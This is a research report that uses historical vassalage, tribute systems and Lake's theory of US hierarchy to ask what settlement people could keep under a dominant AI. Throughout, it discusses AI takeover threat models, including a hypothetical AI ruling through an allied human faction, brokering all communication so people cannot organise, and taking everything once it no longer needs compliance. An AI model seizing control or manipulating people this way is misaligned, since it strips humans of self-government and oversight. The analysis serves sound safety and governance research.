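# Hierarchy and vassalage between states as models for a settlement between people and a dominant AI

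## Subordinate states, and why they are compared with people under a dominant AI

Suzerainty is an arrangement in which a stronger state controls some of a weaker state's affairs, usually war and diplomacy, but leaves it its own government. Hittite kings wrote treaties of this kind in the second millennium BC, and Britain still had similar arrangements with several hundred Indian states in the 1940s. The weaker state conceded primacy and often paid tribute, but many such states kept their own rulers and made their own laws for generations. If an AI became stronger than all human institutions, could people keep self-government by conceding primacy in the same way?

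In this report, an AI is dominant if people could neither defeat nor compel it, whether it is one system or many acting together. Without assuming that such an AI would be kind, the question is what interests the stronger party would need to have, and what the weaker party would still need to be able to do or withhold, for the stronger party's restraint to last.

Some researchers now expect a dominant AI within a few years. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and had just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems with goals of their own would "call the shots", and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Even if people survived, he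 said, it would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty and self-determination" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). In an interview published on 16 November, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Others have begun to describe losing control as tolerable. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo 2026) describes conversations in San Francisco in which "handover", the ceding of humanity's future to a benevolent AI, counts as one of the better outcomes. Teslo objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world. After either a takeover or a handover, AI would direct human affairs. Subordinate states are worth comparing because they lost some control over their own affairs but kept some.

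### Kinds of subordination

Scholars of international relations use *anarchy* to mean the absence of any authority above states, not disorder. When Russia and Japan bargained over Korea and Manchuria in 1903, no court above them could have held either to a compromise. In a *hierarchy*, one state accepts another's authority over some of its actions. The extent of that authority varies. West Germany during the Cold War followed the United States on defence but ran its own courts and schools. Anarchy and hierarchy can exist side by side. Lake (2007), in *Escape from the State of Nature*, called it a fallacy of division to infer from the lack of a world government that every relation between two states is anarchic. He argues that the stronger state's authority comes from an exchange, in which it provides order and the weaker state complies, rather than from prior law.

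The review essay *Hierarchies in World Politics* distinguishes a narrow sense of hierarchy, a relation of legitimate authority, from a broad one that includes organised inequality of any sort. In the broad sense, a dominant AI would stand in a hierarchy over people simply by being dominant. The narrow sense suits a discussion of settlements better, since the weaker party to a settlement has accepted it, however reluctantly.

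A *suzerain* is a ruler or state with supremacy over another state that keeps its own government. Hittite kings were suzerains whose treaties listed the favours they had done the vassal, then set out the vassal's duties, and required regular public readings in the vassal's land. A *tributary* (or vassal) state governs itself and owes the suzerain tribute, ritual deference or military service, like the Malay states whose rulers sent golden flowers to the king of Siam. A *protectorate* has given another state control of its defence and foreign relations, usually by treaty, as Cambodia did with France in 1863. Under *indirect rule*, the dominant party rules through a local government or elite that it supports. In 1594 Philip II of Spain ordered his governors in the Philippines to have local chiefs govern their own people, provided that the Crown still received its tribute.

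The labels overlap, and they fit poorly into modern international law because it treats a state as either sovereign or not. Britain regarded Tibet as being under Chinese suzerainty until 2008, when its foreign secretary dismissed the word as an anachronism.

### What a subordinate still decides

Autonomy is the range of matters that a subordinate state decides for itself. Internal autonomy covers its own government, including its courts, taxes, religion and choice of ruler. External autonomy covers its dealings with others, above all war and alliances. A protectorate by definition gives up external autonomy, while a tributary may keep much of it. The emirate of Granada, for example, paid tribute to Castile for long periods but still looked for allies in Morocco.

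Lake's work on states does not apply these terms to people and a dominant AI, and they fit that case only partly. Internal autonomy would cover local law, schooling, property and family life. External autonomy is harder to place, since humanity as a whole has no foreign ministry and no one to conduct diplomacy with. Its nearest counterpart is probably the power to act on whatever could threaten the dominant party, for instance by building a rival AI or by controlling the chips and power stations the AI runs on. A suzerain that cared about its own security would want those powers for itself.

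Another distinction is between powers that a subordinate holds by right and powers that the dominant party has merely left alone. A subordinate holds a power by right if a treaty or settled custom assigns it, so that the dominant party would break its word by taking it. Many remote districts in old empires, by contrast, ran their own affairs only because no official had yet thought them worth governing directly. The two conditions can look the same for a century, with the same village judge and the same light taxes. The difference becomes visible when the dominant party gains a reason to intervene, such as the discovery of silver in the district.

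Philosophers in the republican tradition hold that a person is unfree under a master who could interfere at will, even if that master is mild. They call the absence of such power non-domination. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, includes non-domination among six groups of conditions for judging government by an AI far more capable than the people under it. A human community that a dominant AI simply ignored would fail this condition, even if its members lived comfortably. But a formal right protects a subordinate only to the extent that the stronger party loses something by violating it, and that loss depends on what each side could get without an agreement.

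### War as a failed bargain

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so it is puzzling that they don't settle in advance on whatever the war would have decided. Fearon (1995) built the standard model around this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. In his example, two parties are dividing $100, and each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war that costs each side $20. War is then worth an average of $30 to each party, so any peaceful split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off.

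The parties need not be equals. Suppose that two parties divide 100, that the stronger would win a war with probability 0.9, and that each side would lose 5 by fighting. The stronger can expect 90 − 5 = 85 from war and will accept no less in a deal. The weaker can expect 10 − 5 = 5. These two figures are what the parties get if they reach no bargain, and together they are called the *disagreement point*. Any deal that gives the weaker party between 5 and 15 is better than war for both, and these deals form the *bargaining range*. The range is 10 wide because war would destroy 10 in total.

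So even a party with a one-in-ten chance of winning need not accept terms worth less than 5 to it, and may hope for as much as 15. The minimum is its expected winnings minus its own losses from fighting, and the maximum is its expected winnings plus the *stronger* party's losses from fighting. Much of what the weaker party can hope for therefore depends on how much the stronger party would lose by fighting it.

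Now let the stronger party grow, so that next year it would win with probability 0.99.

| | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger party's chance of winning | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| War is worth, to the stronger | 85 | 94 |
| War is worth, to the weaker | 5 | −4 |
| Weaker party's share in deals that beat war for both | 5 to 15 | 0 to 6 |

Suppose the two had agreed on 10 for the weaker party. Next year that deal would leave the stronger party with 90, while a war would bring it 94, so its threat to fight is believable and the old terms no longer bind. A deal that gave the weaker party only 5 would be little more secure. The stronger party would rather honour that deal than fight, but it could instead demand everything, because the weaker party would rather have nothing than lose another 4 in a hopeless war.

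This is a *commitment problem*, in which a party, especially one growing stronger, cannot make a believable promise to keep today's terms. The problem arises even though neither side in the example is lying and both know the odds in both years. The stronger side may sincerely wish this year that it could bind itself, but it cannot, because there is no authority above the two of them to enforce the promise.

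How much harm follows depends on how long the future is. If there are only two years to divide, the stronger party can compensate the weaker one in advance. A war this year, with both years' 100 going to the winner, is worth 15 to the weaker party (a tenth of 200, less 5), so a first-year share of 20 would satisfy it even if it got nothing afterwards. This remedy fails over a long future. If the 100 comes every year without end, and each year counts for 5% less than the one before, the whole stream is worth 2,000 and war now is worth 195 to the weaker party. Peace is worth at most 114 to it, because the stronger party can concede no more than the entire 100 this year, and all the later years, when the weaker party will have almost no bargaining power, add only about 14. On these numbers, the weaker party does better to attack at once, even with a nine-in-ten chance of losing. Fearon's general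 result is similar. A declining state fights when the coming loss of power is large compared with the cost of war, and it does so because "it fears the peace it will have to accept", not because it fears a later attack.

Fearon allows that bargaining can also fail for other reasons. Each side may hide its strength or bluff about its resolve, and a few prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide. For people facing an AI that is still improving, the shift in power seems the more basic difficulty, because it would remain even if both sides were completely honest. Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts of power underlie several kinds of commitment problem that had seemed separate. People also cannot count on repeated dealings, the usual cure for distrust, because they could not retaliate if the first betrayal killed them. Fearon compares preemptive war to two gunslingers, each of whom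 could shoot the other in the back.

The bargaining model also has little to offer when one side is far stronger. If the stronger party's chance of winning rises to 0.999 and its cost of war falls to 0.1, the weaker party can hope for at most 0.2 out of 100. For this reason, Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the model to AI with roughly human-level power and sets aside anything dramatically stronger, remarking that nobody needs a theory of strategy to explain why people step on ant-hills. A dominant AI is, by definition, close to the point where the model stops being useful. Fear of war would not explain why people under such an AI kept a substantial share of anything. The AI would have to lose something else by taking that share.

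### Conquest as the usual analogy

Writers who use historical examples to think about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, have mostly chosen conquests. The best-known example, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020), discusses two Spanish conquerors in the Americas and a Portuguese commander in the Indian Ocean. All three beat opponents who vastly outnumbered them, which suggests that an AI might not need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take it over. Kokotajlo cautions that he is not a historian and that a set of case studies proves nothing about AI.

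The Cortés story also involves subordination. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops at the final assault in 1521, and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. Those allies included the city of Tlaxcala, which had sheltered him after an earlier defeat. He needed them only until the Aztecs fell, and the Spanish later took control of the whole region, breaking the treaties they had signed. This repeats the pattern of the worked example, with the allies' own victory causing the shift in power. Still, although Tlaxcala lost its independence, it kept a native town government and certain royal privileges long into the colonial period.

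*Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* applies the same comparison to several AI factions racing one another. A faction with human allies might act sooner because of the strength those allies add, so people would have something to bargain with while the race lasted. The essay takes a bleak view of the terms, since an AI that depended on human cooperation might use terror to get it.

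Subordination short of conquest appears to have received much less attention. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that risk scenarios usually show a fairly sudden loss of control. They describe a slow one, in which machines replace people in the economy, the state and culture, and people gradually lose influence without anyone having made a bargain over it. The essay *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* is closer to the subject. It responds to a parable by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which sparrows plan to raise an owl as their servant, by describing three outcomes short of catastrophe: mutualism, conflict avoidance and indifference. Mutualism resembles the better tributary relations, in which both sides gained. Under indifference, people would be left alone but would have no right to be.

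Relations between states provide far more cases than the conquistadors do, but they have the same limit. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled are of comparable intelligence, and that the theories depend on this assumption. It held for every suzerain and vassal on record. A vassal could mislead its overlord's envoys about the size of the harvest, and it could judge for itself whether to trust the overlord's promises. People dealing with a much more capable mind might be unable to do either.

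## The United States and its subordinates: order in exchange for deference

A party that would easily win a war needs some reason other than fear of war not to take everything. David Lake, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argues that a dominant state holds back to keep its authority. If it exploits its subordinates, it may still be able to force them to do things, but they stop believing that they ought to obey, and other states stop helping it punish the disobedient. Lake developed this theory mainly for the United States and its allies, and tested it on data from 1950 to 2000.

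### Authority as an exchange

Lake (2009), in *Regional hierarchy*, defines authority as rightful rule. If A has authority over B, A has a right to give B certain orders, and B has a duty to comply if it can. That duty also gives A the right to punish B for disobeying. A robber can make people obey too, but his victims do not think they have a duty to hand over their wallets, and bystanders do not help him against those who refuse. A ruler with authority can coerce a few dissenters because most of its other subjects accept its right to do so.

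Most scholars of international relations assume that the right to command must come from a law. Lake illustrates their view with Arnold Schwarzenegger, who went from film actor to governor of California because voters elected him to an existing office. No institution gives one state the right to command another, so on this view states can have no authority over each other.

Lake takes his alternative, the exchange of order for compliance, from contract theories of the state and from anthropologists' studies of how early societies formed. He defines order as protection from violence, reasonably secure property and an expectation that people will keep their promises. In return, the ruled comply with the demands the ruler must make to provide it. No court enforces the exchange. It lasts as long as both sides do better by keeping to it, so it can arise between states as well as within them.

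The degree of hierarchy between a dominant state A and a subordinate state B depends on how many kinds of B's actions A may regulate. B might accept an order not to ally with A's rivals but reject an order to fight in A's wars. At one extreme, A has no authority over B, and B is fully sovereign. Empires lie near the other extreme, with protectorates and spheres of influence in between. Counting actions is a crude measure, since control of the army matters more than control of postage, but it allows for a state to be subordinate and still decide most things for itself.

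### Four measures of subordination

Authority depends on what people accept, which is hard to observe across 50 years and well over a hundred countries, so Lake measures four visible ties to the United States instead. He scales each so that its highest value in 1995 equals 1, then adds two of them to make an index of security hierarchy and the other two to make an index of economic hierarchy.

| Measure | How Lake calculates it | Highest in 1995 |
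|---|---|---|
| US troops (security) | Troops stationed in the country, relative to its population | Panama |
| Independent alliances (security) | 1 divided by the number of allies it does not share with the US, counting the country itself as one | Nearly all of the Americas and Western Europe |
| Exchange rate (economic) | Four steps, from a floating currency to adopting the dollar | 11 countries, mostly in the Caribbean and Central America |
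| Trade dependence (economic) | Trade with the US as a share of GDP, minus the shares for the other permanent members of the UN Security Council | Canada |

Troops matter because they limit the host's choices. American forces near the border in South Korea discouraged the South from provoking a war with the North, and would have drawn the United States into any war that the North started. The alliance measure matters because a country with allies of its own can turn to them, which weakens Washington's hold on it. This measure misses informal ties, so Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Israel score zero on it despite their dependence on American protection.

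### What subordinates gave and received

Lake reports four patterns. Subordinate states spend less of their GDP on defence than other states do. They are more open to trade, especially with other subordinates of the same dominant state. The dominant state is more likely to come to their aid in an international crisis, and they are more likely to follow it into war. Nearly all the Latin American states followed the United States into the Second World War, though many contributed no forces. Lake still counts their declarations of war as sacrifices made in deference to the United States, because a state that declares war acquires an enemy.

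The finding on defence spending was the main result of his 2007 article, which concluded that "subordination pays". *Rules and Enforcement*, a chapter of online teaching notes, re-analyses the article's data with a different statistical model, controlling for income, democracy, military capability, other alliances and current disputes. The coefficient on security hierarchy is −1.46, with a standard error of 0.50. Moving from no subordination to Panama's level in 1995 goes with a fall of about 77% in defence spending as a share of GDP, though the data are consistent with anything from 38% to 91%. A rise of 0.1 in security hierarchy goes with a fall of about 14%. Economic hierarchy has no detectable effect, which makes sense if countries are exchanging obedience for protection, since pegging a currency to the dollar does not bring a promise of defence.

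The same notes include a test that is not in Lake's article. The least subordinate countries had a predicted chance of up to 8% of starting a militarised dispute in a given year. The predicted chance was below 1% for countries with the highest security scores, which few ever reached.

Subordinates do not save on defence everywhere. Allen, Flynn and Vandusky-Allen (2015) found that NATO members spent more on defence when the United States had more troops in the surrounding region. An American presence may sometimes draw allies into a joint effort instead of allowing them to do less.

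### Why the dominant state holds back

By this theory, the United States offers other countries protection and restraint in exchange for influence over their foreign policies. Lake (2025), in *What Donald Trump Doesn't Understand About Alliances*, calls allies' low military spending "the price we pay for control". He calculates that if France raised its defence spending to the American share of GDP, it would spend only about $46 billion more, compared with an American defence budget of almost $842 billion. The United States exercised this control in 1956, when Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt without asking Washington. President Eisenhower threatened to bankrupt Britain, and Britain withdrew.

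But states accept this sort of control only if they expect the dominant state to use it with some regard for their interests. If the dominant state failed to defend its subordinates, or used its position to rob them, they would stop regarding its commands as legitimate. It therefore has a reason to limit its own freedom in ways that others can see. The method Lake stresses most is acting through organizations in which subordinates have a voice. NATO turned an American commitment to West Germany into a commitment shared with other European states. In 1965, when American troops invaded the Dominican Republic, the Organization of American States made the operation multilateral within days, and a Brazilian general later took command.

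Such devices can also be mostly for show. The Latin American force in the Dominican Republic never exceeded 14% of the number of American troops, and the Organization gave its support after the invasion had begun. The dominant state also does not bind itself completely. Lake observes that it may leave its promises of defence somewhat vague, so that subordinates do not start fights believing it must rescue them.

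Having many subordinates can strengthen the dominant state against each one. After the war, Washington could press European governments for concessions by threatening to rearm West Germany without them. Latin American governments voted for trade sanctions against Cuba in 1964, giving the American campaign a legitimacy that Washington could not have given it alone. Similarly, if some human communities accepted a dominant AI's authority, the AI might find it easier to punish those that refused. Lake's theory offers people some hope that the AI would restrain itself, but only if it gains from willing compliance. An AI that could run its own power stations and build its own chips would lose little if people stopped thinking they ought to obey it.

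### Rule through an allied faction

In his earlier work, Lake treated the citizens of a subordinate state as a single party to the exchange with the dominant state. In *Indirect Rule*, Lake (2024) distinguishes between groups within the subordinate state. The dominant state supports a local group whose wishes are fairly close to its own, and in return the group adopts policies that the dominant state prefers. The bargain has to benefit this group, but it may leave the rest of the population worse off.

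*How to Run an Empire* (Lake, 2020) models this reasoning by treating policy as a point on a line from 0 to 1. The local opposition wants 0, the dominant state wants 1, and a potential ally wants a point between them, such as 0.5. On its own, the allied group moves policy up from 0 by its political effort multiplied by its leader's competence. If its effort is 0.6 and its leader's competence is 0.5, policy is set at 0.3.

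Now suppose that the dominant state adds support worth 0.6, partly as resources for suppressing the opposition and partly as a payment to the allied group. Policy moves to 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. The allied group is now 0.1 away from its preferred policy instead of 0.2, and it also has the payment. The opposition is now 0.6 away from its preferred policy instead of 0.3. If the opposition is most of the country, most people are worse off under an arrangement that their government freely agreed to. The dominant state has spent 0.6 to move policy by 0.3, which is worthwhile if it values a full unit of policy at more than 2. That value depends on what Lake calls the specific assets at risk, such as a canal or a military base that a hostile government could take or make useless.

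If the dominant state could instead get its way by force, the allied group must offer it at least as much as it would expect to get from fighting. The disagreement point of the bargaining model therefore still sets a minimum for the dominant state's share.

Lake begins with two leaders whom the United States supported. Adolfo Díaz, president of Nicaragua from 1911 to 1917 and again from 1926 to 1929, relied on US Marines to put down a rebellion in 1912. Konrad Adenauer, chancellor of West Germany from 1949 to 1963, won four national elections. Lake attributes the difference partly to the size of the group that shared American aims. A small group can hold power only by excluding everyone else, and the hierarchy looks illegitimate to most of the population. When the group is large, subordination is compatible with democracy and can look like ordinary cooperation between equals.

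| | Caribbean and Central America, 1898–1932 | Western Europe, 1945–1955 |
|---|---|---|
| Allied group's closeness to US aims | Moderate | High |
| Competence of local leaders | Low to moderate | High |
| Cost to the US of fighting | Low | High |
| Cost to the US of replacing a leader | Low | High |
| Cost to the US of supporting the group | Low | Moderate |
| What Lake expects | Indirect rule with frequent changes of leader, and sometimes force | Indirect rule, or rule by the local group without US support |

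European voters probably fared better because many of them already wanted roughly what Washington wanted, and because their leaders would have been hard to replace. Neither condition held in the Caribbean basin. According to *Hierarchy in the Caribbean and Central America* (2024), a chapter of Lake's book, regional elites could not impose their preferred policies on the mass of the people without American support. The public's resistance was mostly expressed as anti-Americanism.

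The arrangement also carries risks for the dominant state. Fordham, a political scientist at Binghamton University who reviewed the book, notes that keeping an ally in power can be expensive and that the ally may drag its patron into unwanted conflicts. He finds the case studies persuasive, but thinks they show more than one process and much unexplained variation in how people resisted. Lake's chapter on the Arab Middle East describes small elite regimes that gave Washington few concessions and exploited its support. In a lecture at Clark University, Lake said that the United States wanted governments there to be both legitimate at home and loyal to it, but could probably have only one.

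Lake does not write about AI, but his revision suggests a less equal settlement than one between an AI and humanity as a whole. A dominant AI could do without everyone's agreement by supporting a company, party or government whose aims were close enough to its own and letting that group keep the others in order. Outsiders might see a human government still in charge, with courts and elections, and not realize how much its position depended on the AI.

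### Is it authority?

The most common complaint against Lake is that he mistakes coercion for consent. He says he chose measures of ties that subordinates could have refused or loosened over time, and that keeping them therefore amounts to accepting American authority. This argument is fairly convincing for West Germany but less so for Panama, where the United States used its bases in 1989 to overthrow and seize the ruler, Manuel Noriega. Six years later, Panama had the highest security score of any country. Canada's top score for economic subordination may also reflect its location more than any view about legitimate rule. The scores measure dependence, and Lake has to infer acceptance from the fact that the dependence lasted.

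MacDonald (2017), in *Embedded authority*, cites Lake's concession in earlier work that negotiated hierarchy might be almost prohibitively expensive for the dominant state. To explain some cases, Lake relied instead on coercion by technologically superior societies. That exception is awkward for extending the theory to AI, because technological superiority is what would make the AI dominant.

The correlations may also reflect which states became subordinate. *Hierarchy and war*, by van Beek, Lopate and colleagues, presents a computer model in which states bargain over disputes and can pay tribute to a great power in return for security. States can join, leave or switch hierarchies, or remain outside them. In the simulations, as in the historical record, members of the same hierarchy seldom fight each other, and most conflicts are between states in different hierarchies. The model suggests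 that this is partly because pairs of states that are already hostile sort themselves into different hierarchies, which changes where wars happen without making them more frequent. Peace among a dominant state's subordinates may therefore be due partly to which states joined, and not only to the dominant state.

A statistical problem in Lake's own work supports the same conclusion. When he adds variables for each region, his measures of hierarchy usually stop being significant. He replies that subordinates cluster by region, which makes the effects of hierarchy and region almost impossible to separate. If he is right, the data cannot rule out that something else about Western Europe or the Americas explains the results. Southeast Asia is also a problem for his theory, because the regional association ASEAN became a working security organisation only after the United States had withdrawn from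 Vietnam. South America fits better, since Argentina and Brazil learned to manage their rivalry under American predominance, while India and Pakistan, which were not under such predominance, did not.

MacDonald's own objection is that Lake looks at states in pairs, when authority often depends on a wider web of relationships. In his view, dominant states rule less by formal commands than by informal practices and manipulation, and they share authority with local intermediaries whose positions come from their ties to others. One such intermediary is the broker, who connects people who have no other link. In his 2024 book, Lake partly answers this objection by putting an intermediary at the centre of the theory, but he still says little about ties among subordinates. Those ties could matter a great deal for people dealing with an AI. If every government communicated with the others through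 the AI's systems, the AI would be the broker in all their relationships, and they would find it hard to organise against it.

### Three Pacific states with a written right to leave

Coercion and consent are easier to tell apart where the subordinate has agreed to specific written terms and may end the agreement. The United States has such agreements, called Compacts of Free Association, with three island states that it administered after the Second World War: the Federated States of Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and Palau. The compacts took effect in 1986 for Micronesia and the Marshall Islands and in 1994 for Palau. They give Washington full authority over the islands' defence, including the right to keep out other countries' armed forces. In return, Washington defends the islands, pays for part of their public services and lets their citizens live and work in the United States.

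The islands otherwise govern themselves, and they keep more control over their foreign relations than most historical protectorates did. Each has a seat at the United Nations. The Marshall Islands and Palau recognise Taiwan, while Micronesia recognises China. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, filed cases at the International Court of Justice against nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States.

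Either side may end a compact, though an island government needs its voters' approval in a plebiscite. Even then, separate security agreements with Micronesia and the Marshall Islands let the United States keep foreign militaries out until both sides agree to end that power. Consent to a compact could also be hard to win. Palau's constitution required a three-quarters majority to allow nuclear materials into the country, and repeated votes on the compact fell short. Palauans approved the compact in 1993, after lowering the threshold.

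The latest renewal suggests that the islands can bargain because they occupy an area of ocean that Washington wants to deny to a rival. Funding for Micronesia and the Marshall Islands lapsed in 2023, and Congress was slow to approve new terms. In February 2024 the president of Palau wrote to a US senator that China had offered to fill every hotel room in his country. A month later Congress passed a package worth about $7.1 billion over 20 years for the three states. China was not the only reason, since the Marshall Islands also host an American missile range. A treaty could give people the same right to leave a dominant AI's protection, but they would have little use for it with no rival protector to turn to.

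### Tariffs and Greenland

Under the second Trump administration, which began in 2025, the United States has abandoned much of its restraint. In an essay written in March 2025, Lake argued that by imposing tariffs on allies and threatening to seize Greenland and the Panama Canal, Donald Trump was breaking "the most basic rule of leadership", since others follow only a leader who takes them where they want to go. Lake expected bullying to win concessions in the short run but reduce American influence later, as allies armed themselves and made their own deals with China.

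In *The Predatory Hegemon*, Walt (2026) calls a state that follows this policy a predatory hegemon, meaning one that would rather gain at its partner's expense than accept a deal in which both gain but the partner gains more. Such a state treats allies much as it treats rivals and expects repeated displays of submission. Walt argues that the United States mostly behaved otherwise during the Cold War because its leaders thought they needed prosperous allies to contain the Soviet Union. On this account, the dominant state restrains itself out of self-interest, so its restraint may end when its leaders see that interest differently.

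The pressure worked in the short run. The European Union accepted a one-sided trade deal in July 2025, hoping to keep American support for Ukraine. Japan and South Korea pledged investments in return for lower tariffs, and South Korea's president gave Trump a large gold crown. The White House cited trade deals and foreign investment as proof of success. Walt replies that the administration has exaggerated the benefits, and that the victims can reduce their dependence on the United States in a world with several great powers. He concedes that weaker states will tolerate a lot if they need the hegemon's market or face a worse threat elsewhere.

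Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, was a harder test because the demand was for land. The demand was a claim for tribute, according to an essay published by Aarhus University. Trump had said the United States had subsidised Denmark for years and that it was "time for Denmark to give back". When Denmark refused in early 2026 to discuss a sale, he announced a 10% tariff on eight NATO allies. According to Lawfare, the allies stayed united and openly considered retaliating, including with European tariffs on $108 billion of trade. Trump then dropped his threats of force and tariffs at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

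Sevenard and Cook, in *Greenland is a test of US power*, think the damage may be permanent even so. Like Lake, they describe the alliance as a trade of security for acceptance of American leadership, and they predict that Japan and South Korea will now doubt American guarantees and may seek nuclear weapons of their own. The retreat at Davos is ambiguous evidence for Lake's theory, because the allies had a large market with which to threaten retaliation, and Trump could have backed down for fear of losing trade, not out of concern for legitimacy. Denmark's response fits the theory better. According to the theory, subordinates spend less on defence because they trust their protector, and Denmark committed about $13 billion to defending the Arctic when its protector threatened it.

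## China, Korea and Vietnam: tribute and self-government under the Ming and Qing

Korea sent tribute to emperors in China for about five hundred years, from the founding of its Chosŏn dynasty in 1392 until 1894. The United States has led its alliances for only about eighty. The tribute went first to the Ming dynasty and, from 1637, to the Qing, founded by the Manchus of the north-east. For nearly all of that time Koreans chose their own kings and ran their own courts, taxes and army. Vietnam governed itself on similar terms after driving out Ming forces that had occupied it for twenty years. Both countries were small beside China, and Vietnam was never larger than a single Chinese province. China may have left them alone for so long partly because of the effort needed to conquer them.

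### What tribute involved

A tribute mission entered China at an appointed border town or port, and only some of its members could travel on to the capital. *Balancing in a Hierarchical System* (Shu 2011) describes a typical visit. The envoys stayed in an official residence and drew allowances from the Chinese treasury. At court they received a patent of appointment for their ruler, with a noble rank and a seal. They attended banquets and performed the kowtow, kneeling three times and bowing their heads to the ground three times each time they knelt. The emperor gave them gifts, and an usher escorted them back to the border.

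The patent and seal were the main instruments of *investiture*, by which the emperor recognised a foreign ruler as the lawful king of his country. Rivals at home found it harder to challenge a king who had them. The king was also expected to use the Chinese calendar, which counted years from the start of the emperor's reign, so every dated letter he sent to China acknowledged that reign.

Wealth often flowed from the suzerain to the tributary. Kim (2017), in *Rethinking the Traditional East Asian Regional Order*, explains that Chinese hosts followed a Confucian principle of "offering more and taking less" and paid almost all the expenses of envoys and the merchants who came with them. Tributary rulers therefore wanted to send missions more often than the Ming wanted to receive them. In 1372 the first Ming emperor, Hongwu, limited Korea and six other countries to one mission every three years.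 The Ryukyu Islands, which he left off the list, sent about two a year. Tributaries that adopted more Chinese practices ranked higher and could come more often. But not all tributaries profited. Korea's missions to the Qing began as a condition of surrender, and Korea had to host a great many Qing embassies in return.

Nobody at the Ming or Qing court spoke of a "tribute system". Ma (2019) traces the concept to a 1941 article by the historians John King Fairbank and Teng Ssu-yu, and Kim calls it a Western invention. The Chinese word *gong*, usually translated as tribute, could mean a gift from any inferior to a superior. Chen (2019), in *The Chinese Tributary System and Traditional International Order in East Asia*, prefers to speak of a system of investitures and tributes.

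The objection matters because a single name suggests a single contract. The Qing dealt with Korea through its Ministry of Rites and with Mongols and Tibetans through a separate office, and traded with some Europeans without investing anyone as king. No document listed what a tributary owed and what it could keep. Shu's *Hegemon and Instability* cites the historian Wang Gungwu's observation that China never tried to be precise about what tributary status meant. Most of a tributary's autonomy therefore consisted of powers that China had left alone, and only custom made them look like rights.

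### Korea under the Ming

The founder of Chosŏn, Yi Sŏnggye, came to power by refusing to fight the Ming. In 1388 his king sent him north to attack them over disputed territory, but he turned his army round and overthrew the king. The Hongwu emperor still distrusted Yi, never granted his request for investiture, and by 1397 had barred Korean envoys from Ming territory. Later Korean kings received investiture routinely.

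Korean kings made their own laws, appointed their own officials and raised their own troops. The emperor confirmed their heirs but seldom had much influence over the choice. The Ming repeatedly declined to approve Prince Kwanghae as heir, but he still became king in 1608. Korea had less freedom over its formal standing. It could not claim equality with China, turn to another suzerain or set its own tribute. In the early fifteenth century, the Ming demanded horses, eunuchs and young women for the palace.

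Korea had a foreign policy of its own, although on paper a tributary had none. *Did Confucius Dream about the Balance of Power?* (Solovyov, 2025) cites a line from the *Book of Rites*, a Confucian classic, that forbids a retainer to conduct diplomacy. Korea still exchanged embassies with Japan until 1811, when it stopped because of the expense. According to *The Nature and Linkages of China's Tributary System* (Andornino, 2006), the king of Chosŏn Korea was both a tributary to the Ming and a patron to lesser peoples.

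The Ming defended Korea when Japan invaded in 1592. In May of that year Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had just unified Japan, sent about 160,000 troops into Korea as the first step towards conquering China. Seoul fell within three weeks, and King Sŏnjo fled to the Chinese border. A Ming army of about 40,000 arrived the next winter and, with Korean forces on land and sea, pushed the Japanese back to the south coast. Japan attacked again in 1597 and withdrew at the end of 1598, after Hideyoshi's death.

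The Ming were also protecting themselves, since a Japanese conquest of Korea would have brought Hideyoshi to their frontier, and most Koreans understood this. Korea also lost some control over its affairs by relying on Ming help. Ming officials negotiated with Japan about Korea's future largely without the Koreans. Sŏnjo, whose subjects had seen him run away, played down his own generals' victories and gave the credit to the Ming, because his throne now depended more on the emperor's backing than on his own record.

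### The terms of 1637

A generation later the Ming could no longer protect Korea. The Manchus invaded in 1627 and again in the winter of 1636–37, after Korean envoys refused to honour the Manchu ruler as emperor. King Injo held out for about six weeks in a mountain fortress near Seoul, then surrendered and kowtowed to the Manchu ruler.

Injo had to hand over his Ming patent and seal, adopt the Qing calendar and send two of his sons to live as hostages. He promised to pay annual tribute in gold, silver, rice and cloth, to supply troops and ships for the war against the Ming, and to stop building fortifications. These terms were harsher than any the Ming had set, but they left him on his throne and put no Manchu officials in his government. The Qing wanted supplies, soldiers and a safe flank while they fought a much larger enemy, and a frightened king could probably provide these more cheaply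 than an occupation.

The Qing eased their terms once that enemy was gone. They took Beijing in 1644, sent the princes home the following year and cut the tribute sharply over the next century. The younger prince became King Hyojong in 1649 and planned an attack on the Qing but never carried it out. He sent riflemen to help them fight Russians on the Amur River in 1654 and 1658. After that the Qing asked little of Korea except ceremony and an orderly border, and for two hundred years they hardly interfered in its government.

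### Vietnam's revolt and its return to tribute

Hongwu left his successors a list of fifteen states not to invade, including Vietnam and Korea. His son, the Yongle emperor, invaded Vietnam within ten years of Hongwu's death.

*War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy* (Kang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) traces the Ming war in Vietnam to an attempt to rescue a deposed dynasty. In 1400 a minister named Hồ Quý Ly overthrew the Trần dynasty, which the Ming recognised, and a member of the Trần family asked China for help. The Ming sent troops and an envoy to restore a Trần king, but the Vietnamese ambushed and killed them just over the border. The Yongle emperor then sent 215,000 men, who conquered the country in 1407, and the Ming stayed to govern it as part of China.

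Lê Lợi, who led the revolt against Ming rule, lost so badly in 1422 that he sued for peace. But later Ming emperors came to think Vietnam was not worth the trouble of holding, and in 1427 Lê Lợi defeated an army of 100,000 at the Chi Lăng pass. He promptly offered to be a vassal and pay tribute "as has been the custom". The Ming emperor replied with an edict that put him "temporarily" in charge of the country, as though he were an imperial appointee. By 1431 the two courts had settled into regular relations.

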